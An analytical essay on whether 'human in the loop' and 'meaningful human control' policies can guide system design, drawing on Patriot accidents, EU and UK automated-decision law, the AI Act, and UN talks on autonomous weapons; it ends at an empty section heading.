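# Whether "meaningful human control" and "human in the loop" policies can guide the design of automated systems

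## How people and machines share decisions, and what responsibility means

Human control over automation involves deciding how a person and a machine should divide the work of making a decision, and who is responsible for the result. Lawmakers and armed forces often address this by requiring a "human in the loop", roughly a person who must approve what the machine does, or "meaningful human control", which is control that is real and not only formal. Much of the attention has gone to weapons, but similar demands exist for self-driving cars and surgical robots. It is much less clear how an engineer can use these phrases to choose between possible designs.

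Patriot is an American air defence missile system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the air and supports or starts attacks on them. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the object an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired without a view of the wider air traffic because their communications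 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Almost everything the crew knew about the object came from the machine that had misclassified it. They could still have held fire, and according to the inquiry, a delay would probably have saved the Tornado because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system, and nothing on the screen gave this crew a reason to wait.

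### Four functions and who performs them

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers an influential way to describe how people and machines share decisions. Their model has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can make each function fully manual, fully automatic or anything in between, independently of the others.

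In the Patriot battery, the radar and the IFF equipment acquired the information. The computer analysed it by comparing the object's flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The crew contributed almost entirely to the third function, choosing whether to fire. The machine then guided the missile to its target.

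Function allocation is the designer's decision about who does each job and how much of it. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes the work people still do, so the designer can't simply hand over tasks one at a time and leave the person the rest. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives the example of a machine that takes over carrying out an action, which may give someone the new task of supervising it. Supervising is harder than it looks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with air defence systems, and recalls that an American general described the problem after the 2003 shootdowns as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

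The functions also depend on each other. An operator may make the final decision while the aid (the automated part, which classifies cases or recommends an action) supplies all the evidence, already interpreted. The operator then has no independent evidence against which to check the aid's recommendation.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms cover much less than the four functions do, because they describe only what has to happen between the machine's choice of an action and the action itself. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person actively approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons this way.

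Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An older scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because the computer needs the person's approval to act at level 5 but not at level 6. A single machine can combine arrangements. Their example is a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere.

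Patriot has a mode for each of the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Accounts differ on which mode was in use when the Tornado was shot down. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. The news site Breaking Defense says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The mode matters if a crew hesitates, because the system will then fire only in automatic mode. It hardly matters if the crew believes the identification on the screen, because they will either authorise the engagement or let it proceed.

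Writers do not always distinguish a person's position in relation to the loop from the effect that person has. Human Rights Watch counts some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" because it considers the supervision too limited to make a difference. Baum and Laux use the labels only for causal position. By their definition, a mandatory sign-off puts someone in the loop even if it has become routine, and whether that person has the information, ability and authority to make the position effective is a separate question. Their usage is more helpful here because it lets us ask whether people in the loop are effective, rather than making that true by definition.

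### Kinds of responsibility

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean different things, including being in charge of something, causing it or deserving blame for it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) adopts distinctions from philosophy and law between four types of responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties that an organisation assigns to a person, who answers to others for them. Causal responsibility is what the person's actions contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame.

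A second Patriot accident shows how far these can diverge. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to double-check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the missile's seeker to find, and it found a US Navy F-18 instead.

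The director had a clear role in controlling engagements. The commanders had in effect made any launch depend on the director's order, but the director either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. The false track and the automatic mode were also necessary causes. An Army board then recommended an official reprimand, which is a disciplinary measure and not a court's finding of liability. The board faulted the director for failing to terminate the engagement after the launch, not for giving the order. Hawley attributed the reprimand to hindsight and thought it unwarranted, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The rest of this account does not depend on Hawley's view of the blame.

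Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's role responsibility can differ from their causal responsibility. An organisation may assign someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. Or the person may have the authority, but work with a system too opaque or too automated for them to use it well. Finally, an operator may be free to override every decision the machine makes and still have little effect on how likely the various outcomes are, because of chance factors in the machine or its surroundings. This third reason only makes sense over many cases, so Douer and Meyer want to measure the average contribution a person can be expected to make in a given system. An accident inquiry instead examines a single past event, in which the same person's contribution may be large or nil.

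### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

We usually think it unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Matthias (2004) builds on this principle in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that a person is rightly responsible only if she knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has real alternatives. By this principle, the operator is responsible for what an ordinary machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

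Matthias argues that machines which keep learning while in use upset this division. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and one day drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. No one had enough control to justly take responsibility, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Douer and Meyer use the term more broadly, for any difficulty in dividing causal responsibility between people and advanced machines.

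A human-in-the-loop rule more or less requires a human expert to check each output and answer for it. Matthias rejects this remedy in a footnote for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because such systems are for places where no expert is available. That reason doesn't apply to the many machines that do have a qualified person beside them. Elsewhere in the paper he makes a better argument, that supervision is impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator or handles too many variables too fast for a person to follow. One of his examples is radar-based flight control, and the Patriot crew was in a similar position.

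Even so, the Tornado case is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's original sense, because people had programmed the criteria that matched the Tornado, rather than the machine learning them in Kuwait. There were people to hold responsible, though they were far from the launcher. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the 2003 shootdowns largely to earlier software choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors, while granting that human error played a part.

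In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) examines how blame for a failure can fall on the person closest to it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited or no power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things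 worse, but argues that their mistakes explain little unless one also considers the design of the control room and the managers who had tolerated faulty equipment.

Rules can make people responsible for automated systems even when they have little control over them. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have upheld this even as software has taken over most of the flying. A requirement for a human in the loop could easily work the same way, because it guarantees an identifiable person to hold responsible, regardless of what that person was able to do.

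It is less clear how common moral crumple zones are. Elish works from a handful of accidents and mostly American press coverage, and some of the accidents fit the concept better than others. In the Air France crash of 2009, another of her cases, the pilots could for some time have recovered from the stall with a standard manoeuvre, so it would be too strong to say they could not prevent the crash. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, where newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians. The two Patriot accidents also differed in how blame was assigned. The RAF inquiry into the Tornado accident listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", but the Army board on the F-18 accident singled out the tactical director.

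### Two questions about a phrase

People who call "human in the loop" an empty phrase may mean either of two things. One is that it doesn't help a designer choose between designs. Suppose an engineer had to improve Patriot after 2003. She could narrow the classification criteria, as the RAF inquiry recommended, give every battery a link to the wider air picture, or build in more time before a launch. All three options are compatible with having a human in the loop, so the phrase doesn't help her rank them.

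The other question is whether the person in a system that complies with the phrase really influences what happens. A phrase can do well on one question and badly on the other. "The operator must press a button before every launch" is good guidance, but an army could comply with it using operators who press the button every time. Influence is also different from safety, since narrower criteria might well have saved the Tornado without giving the Patriot crew any more influence.

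American air and missile defence had a similar policy long before the current debate. Hawley reports that for roughly 20 years, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how people developed or ran the systems, and officials considered it met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is one person's account of one family of weapons, but it suggests that such a policy can do little to guide design or operation.

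Douer and Meyer argue that people often contribute little to a system's outcomes, even when they hold major functions in it. They conclude that broad policies requiring humans in the loop and meaningful human control are misleading and cannot guide decisions about how to involve people. They base this argument on a measure called the responsibility share, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about a system's output that remains once everything the automated aid did is known.

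## What laws mean by a human in the loop

Whether such policies can guide a designer depends partly on what they require of the person in the loop. Civilian law is useful for checking this because its texts are detailed and courts and regulators have begun to interpret them. The relevant rules are the European Union's data protection law, its newer AI Act, and a British law that since February 2026 has depended on the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

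An invented case helps to compare them. A bank clerk receives loan applications, each with a computer-generated score and a recommendation to lend or refuse. Nothing happens until she confirms or changes the recommendation, so she is a human in the loop. She confirms 99 out of every 100, so her override rate (the fraction of recommendations she changes) is 1%. In one version, she has 30 seconds per application and sees only the score. In the other, she has 20 minutes and the applicant's bank statements, and she writes down her own view before she looks at the score.

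A law could require several things of this clerk. It could require her to be present, meaning that no decision happens without her. It could require that she have the authority to depart from the score, the competence to know when she should, or enough information about the applicant and the scoring system. It could also require that she have influence, so that who gets a loan depends on what she does.

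### A ban on decisions without people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article is worded as a right but works as a ban, because an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the ban to a fine of 825 million euros for Uber.

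The wording of Article 22 requires only that a person take part in the decision, since the decision is then arguably not "solely" automated. The article does not specify what that person must know or be able to do. Baum and Laux conclude that a person can satisfy it by approving every decision without any real judgement.

Regulators have read more into the word. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own guidance and that of its European counterparts. It said that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation, not "routinely" apply it, and that they need the "authority and competence" to go against it and a "meaningful" influence on the result. These requirements go well beyond having a person present, but they come from guidance and not from the article itself.

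### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company gave her the score (85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary, *To Score Is to Decide*) and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that only its clients made decisions about people.

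The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to deal with someone. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. It also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would create a loophole, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the lender would not be able to.

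SCHUFA therefore could not avoid the ban by pointing to a person later in the process. The court tested the influence of the score rather than the person's influence, and it was enough that refusals followed low scores. The court did not examine how long anyone at the bank spent on an application or whether they had other evidence.

It is unclear how the judgment applies to the clerk's bank. The finding was about low scores only, so the refusal rate among low scorers matters more than the clerk's overall override rate. Suppose 10 of her 100 applicants have scores that lead to a recommendation to refuse, and her only change is to lend to one of them. The bank then refuses 9 out of 10 low scorers, but the court gave no percentage for "almost all". The court also reasoned about a situation with three parties. If the bank computes its own scores, there is no separate agency to hold to account,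 and the question is again whether the clerk's part keeps the decision from being "solely" automated.

Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision when one lender uses it and only one factor among many when another does. A scoring company therefore can't determine from its own design whether its scores are decisions, but it may have to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its clients will use the scores.

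### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system more directly, by making human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

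Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is being used in decisions about them. As a financial institution, the clerk's bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it.

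Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a machine's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. This requirement is modest, since a provider could arguably meet it with a warning in the manual, and a clerk who is aware of the bias may still have only 30 seconds to review a recommendation.

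A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, which puts people in the loop in the full sense. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do serious harm in those settings, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

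For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Baum and Laux therefore read it as requiring someone on the loop, who is prepared and able to step in. They argue that this may protect people better than a clerk who has to click "approve" every time. Article 14 is also more useful to an engineer than the phrase "human in the loop", because it lists things to build. It is less useful for choosing between two designs that both have a stop function and a clear display.

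None of this binds the bank yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the rules to start only when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

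The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that the people using their AI systems had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but no particular level is required. The separate duty to give high-risk systems competent, trained overseers remains.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

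Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so even on a literal reading, a person's presence alone no longer exempts a decision.

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely open to interpretation, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a test. Someone must be able to make a real difference to the result before it takes effect. That person needs the authority and discretion to change it, and enough competence to judge when a change is right. The ICO considers this a clarification of its earlier position, since it had long told organisations that a token gesture or "rubber stamp" did not count.

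Parliament tightened the definition but also relaxed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank can now generally let a computer decide on loans alone, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether a clerk's involvement is meaningful therefore has less legal effect in Britain than in Germany. If it is not meaningful, the British bank owes applicants these safeguards but does not need one of the three narrow exceptions.

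The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles, on 31 March. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the ICO expected to finish the guidance in the summer.

### Two clerks with the same override rate

The rules differ in which of the five things they require, as the table shows. For the GDPR and the British law, the things marked "required" are required only if the organisation wants to treat the decision as not solely automated.

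| Rule | Presence | Authority | Competence | Information | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on its wording | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Required | Required | Required | Implied, since reviewers must weigh up the recommendation | Required |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not enough if the lender draws strongly on the score | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Decisive, but measured for the score |
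| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An overseer, who need not approve each case (except in biometric identification) | Required | Required | Required about the system, not expressly about the case | Power to override, not actual effect |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's test | Required | Required | Required | Implied by real influence | Required as a real ability, before the decision applies |

The hurried clerk satisfies the wording of Article 22, because she confirms every decision. She probably fails the regulators' version of it, since nobody can assess a score in 30 seconds with nothing to compare it against. For the same reason, she would probably fail the ICO's test, even if her contract gives her full authority to change any result. Under the AI Act, the company that built the scoring system might have met its obligations, with a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation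 bias. The bank would fall short if "necessary support" includes time and access to evidence, which is a natural reading, although Article 26 mentions neither.

The clerk with 20 minutes should pass all of these tests. She has examined each applicant, and if the score is accurate, it is no surprise that she agrees with it 99 times out of 100. SCHUFA is harder to apply to her. A court that looks only at how often refusals follow low scores would treat her like the hurried clerk, but one that asks whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score may well treat her differently, because she would have refused most of those applicants without it. The court in SCHUFA did not have to choose between these readings because both gave the same answer in that case.

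An inspector therefore can't tell from a 1% override rate alone whether a clerk complies. The hurried clerk could even have made her single change by accident. To tell the two clerks apart, the inspector would need to know what each one saw, how long she had, and what she would have done if the score had been different.

### The nominal reviewer

Critics have long argued that such rules produce a nominal reviewer, who formally takes the decision but contributes little to it. In a 2022 survey of policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are often unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look legitimate. The survey predates the AI Act and the new British law, so it can't show that their more detailed duties will fail, but more recent critics have made similar complaints.

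Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), argue that Article 14 assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities to monitor a complex system, spot its faults, interpret its output and know when to stop it. They also think that EU law trusts people too readily, and that it is unclear whether a human reviewer is there to reduce errors or to make the process seem legitimate. The bank can test whether its clerk reduces errors by comparing its error rates with and without her, but that comparison is irrelevant if her job is to give applicants a person to talk to.

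Better-qualified people do not necessarily solve the problem. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers judges who review each output of a high-risk decision support system and decide whether to follow it. Although judges have plenty of authority and professional skill, Banks finds oversight too big a task for them to handle alone.

There is some evidence of nominal review in practice. The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On the AI Act, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published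 by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. The ICO's sample is small and covers only recruitment, and the IAPP article is a practitioner's impression, but both fit the incentives. The clerk needs 50 minutes to review 100 applications at 30 seconds each, but more than 33 hours at 20 minutes each. A bank that thinks the faster review will satisfy the regulator has little reason to pay for the slower one.

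The nominal reviewer may also carry the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent about four seconds misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and so was not blameless. But the design relied on someone staying alert with nothing to do for 19 minutes and then reacting almost instantly. Criminal liability fell on the driver, not Uber, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

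### Making the duties specific

A defender of these laws can reply that this is an argument for writing better duties. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) lists questions that a regulator could turn into requirements: which options the reviewer has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and how far she is accountable and liable for the decision. A rule that credit clerks must see the applicant's income and debts and have at least ten minutes for each decision would be crude, but an engineer could design for it and an inspector could check it.

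Chiodo and colleagues think the law should also specify the form of the interaction. They distinguish a person who can only let the machine's result through or stop it, a person who makes one real choice at the end, and a person whom the machine consults at several points. They read the SCHUFA case as one where a choice at the end had reverted to mere monitoring, and they think repeated consultation would have helped to prevent this. It might, but as they acknowledge, a machine can ask many questions whose answers hardly change the output. They also expect that more exchanges between the person and the machine make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

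Work on specific duties has started. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The Digital Omnibus adds the duties of deployers in Article 26 to the guidelines that the Commission has to write.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with requirements such as staying aware of automation bias. An inspector can confirm from documents that each clerk attended a course and has an override button, so both clerks would pass. To find out whether a clerk catches errors, the bank has to give her some, for example by slipping in applications with scores it knows are wrong and counting how many she changes. The clerk who sees only the score would have almost no way to spot the errors, so this test should distinguish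 the two clerks, which the override rate does not.

The planted errors in such a test would have to be plain mistakes, such as a wrong income, because a bank may wait years to learn who repays and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A clerk who is good at finding plain mistakes may be no better at judging risk, and she may be more alert if she knows about the test. Somebody also has to choose a pass mark. Baum and Laux note that there is no agreed standard for what is "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the system, the person and the setting together. Catching half of the planted errors might be enough if the bank only wants fewer mistakes, but inadequate if the law treats the clerk as an applicant's main protection against the machine.

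## What meaningful human control means in weapons policy

Civilian laws on human oversight mostly concern a person who reviews decisions one at a time. Weapons policy also has to deal with machines that find and attack a target after launch, when there may be no one to review the decision. Since 2014, governments have discussed at the United Nations whether such weapons need "meaningful human control" and what an army would have to do to exercise it.

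### Where the phrase came from

In April 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a paper criticising the UK government's assurance that weapons would always be under human control. The group thought the assurance meant little unless the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and over what. It called for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack.

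In a memo for diplomats that November, Article 36 set out what the phrase requires. It said the people who plan and carry out an attack need enough information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who plan and carry it out must be accountable for the result. Article 36 later explained that it used the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where someone presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. That person is in a similar position to the clerk who has 30 seconds and sees only the score.

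The diplomats represented the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and later set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which keep responsibility for the use of weapons with people but do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

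### One weapon in three designs

A hypothetical loitering munition makes it easier to compare the wordings that states have proposed since then. Loitering munitions are small armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack, then dive on it. The one in this example has a camera and software that recognises tanks, and an army can order it in any of three designs.

In the approval design, the software sends the operator a close-up picture of a suspected tank, and the munition strikes only if she approves within ten seconds. In the veto design, the munition strikes after ten seconds unless she stops it. In the bounded design, a commander sets limits before launch, and nobody can contact the munition afterwards. It may attack one tank, inside a square four kilometres on each side, within 30 minutes, and it destroys itself if it finds none.

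A person is "in the loop" in the approval design, "on the loop" in the veto design and "out of the loop" in the bounded design. These terms don't reliably rank the designs by human control, because the commander in the bounded design may have studied the area for a day, while the operator has ten seconds to decide from a picture.

Whether a design meets Article 36's 2013 version depends on what counts as an "individual attack". If every strike is an attack, the veto and bounded designs fail because they can strike without a positive human action. The approval design requires that action, but the operator probably has too little information. If the launch is the attack, all three designs could pass, provided whoever orders the launch knows enough about the area. An attack in the law of war can consist of many separate shots, so the second reading is possible, but it becomes less plausible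 as the area and the flight time grow.

### The American standard

The United States has never accepted "meaningful human control". Its own standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from January 2023, and *Human Responsibility Retained*, a May 2026 article on the Lieber Institute's law blog at West Point, still treated it as the governing text. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force.

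The approval design is semi-autonomous under the directive, since an operator decides on each target. The other two are autonomous because they can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks, but would not cover a drone that searches for tanks. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for further input. The bounded design might do well on this requirement.

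The directive allows all three designs in principle and leaves reviewers to decide what is "appropriate" for each. It does set some firm requirements for engineers, such as realistic testing and an interface that operators can readily understand. The Lieber Institute article interprets the directive as also requiring that people be able to intervene and override the system when necessary, which would count against the bounded design. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator input after activation.

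American delegates defend this flexibility by arguing that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. A system defending against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. They also argue that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. They add that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them.

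These are reasonable arguments against a rule such as "a person must approve every strike". The article also warns that a rigid requirement could keep operators in constant manual mode, but such a requirement poorly describes what most supporters of human control have proposed, as the UN drafts show.

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith and care describe a person's conduct, so on a natural reading this wording rules out none of the three designs. It would rule out a commander sending the bounded munition into a crowded suburb without checking who lives there. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted in good faith on what their screen showed, and an operator who approves every picture because she has no reason to doubt any of them could be acting in good faith too.

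Some evidence suggests that a flexible standard can weaken under pressure. Journalists have reported that Israel used a system called Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the system reportedly had an error rate of around 10%. If operators confirmed every target they received, about one in ten of the targets they approved was wrong. Israel's military has disputed such accounts, and it does not operate under the American directive. Still, the Lieber Institute article, which is fairly sympathetic to the American position, concludes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" could become nominal oversight in the same way.

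The standard also matters to the companies that supply the technology. In a 2026 contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted additional restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. A supplier that relies on existing policy accepts the directive's flexible standard, under which reviewers could approve something like the bounded design.

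### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The November 2024 version would have prohibited lethal autonomous weapons that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether they can exercise control indirectly beforehand, as in the bounded design, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

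The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft for the 2026 talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), no longer had a separate ban on weapons without human control. It described human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" compliance with international law, and listed measures through which states "should" secure them. Under these measures, a responsible chain of command has to operate the weapon, and people must be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Someone must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must have a mechanism such as self-destruction.

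The bounded design matches the measures on this list. The veto design has a person watching but, as described, no limit on area or time, so whether it passes depends on limits that the army still has to set. The draft's control measures do not apply to the approval design, because the draft covers only weapons that attack "without intervention by a human operator". Yet Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to exclude an operator who approves whatever the computer shows her. The general law of war still applies to her weapon, as it did before anyone coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

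An engineer would learn from the draft which limits to build into the munition but not how tight to make them, since 16 square kilometres and 1,600 might both be "context-appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* adds that the chair had moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move gave the phrase more weight, but it also gave states that saw no need for new obligations a reason to resist it.

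### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, wants binding rules and still uses the original phrase, "meaningful human control", including in the title of its statement of 18 November 2026 (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). In the ICRC's view, people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, which means that they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Its delegate told the expert group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

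The ICRC adds two restrictions that depend on the target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people, partly because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other restriction would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the munition finds it. A tank's status is much less likely to change.

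This wording is the most useful of the policy wordings for choosing between designs. A bounded munition that recognises tanks could be acceptable, but the same munition would be unacceptable if its software recognised buses or soldiers, however small the area. The same restrictions apply to the veto design, because it too can attack without anyone's intervention. They do not give the engineer a size for the area. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the draft measures set no precise limit on area or duration, and argued that states should therefore treat them as a minimum.

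### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

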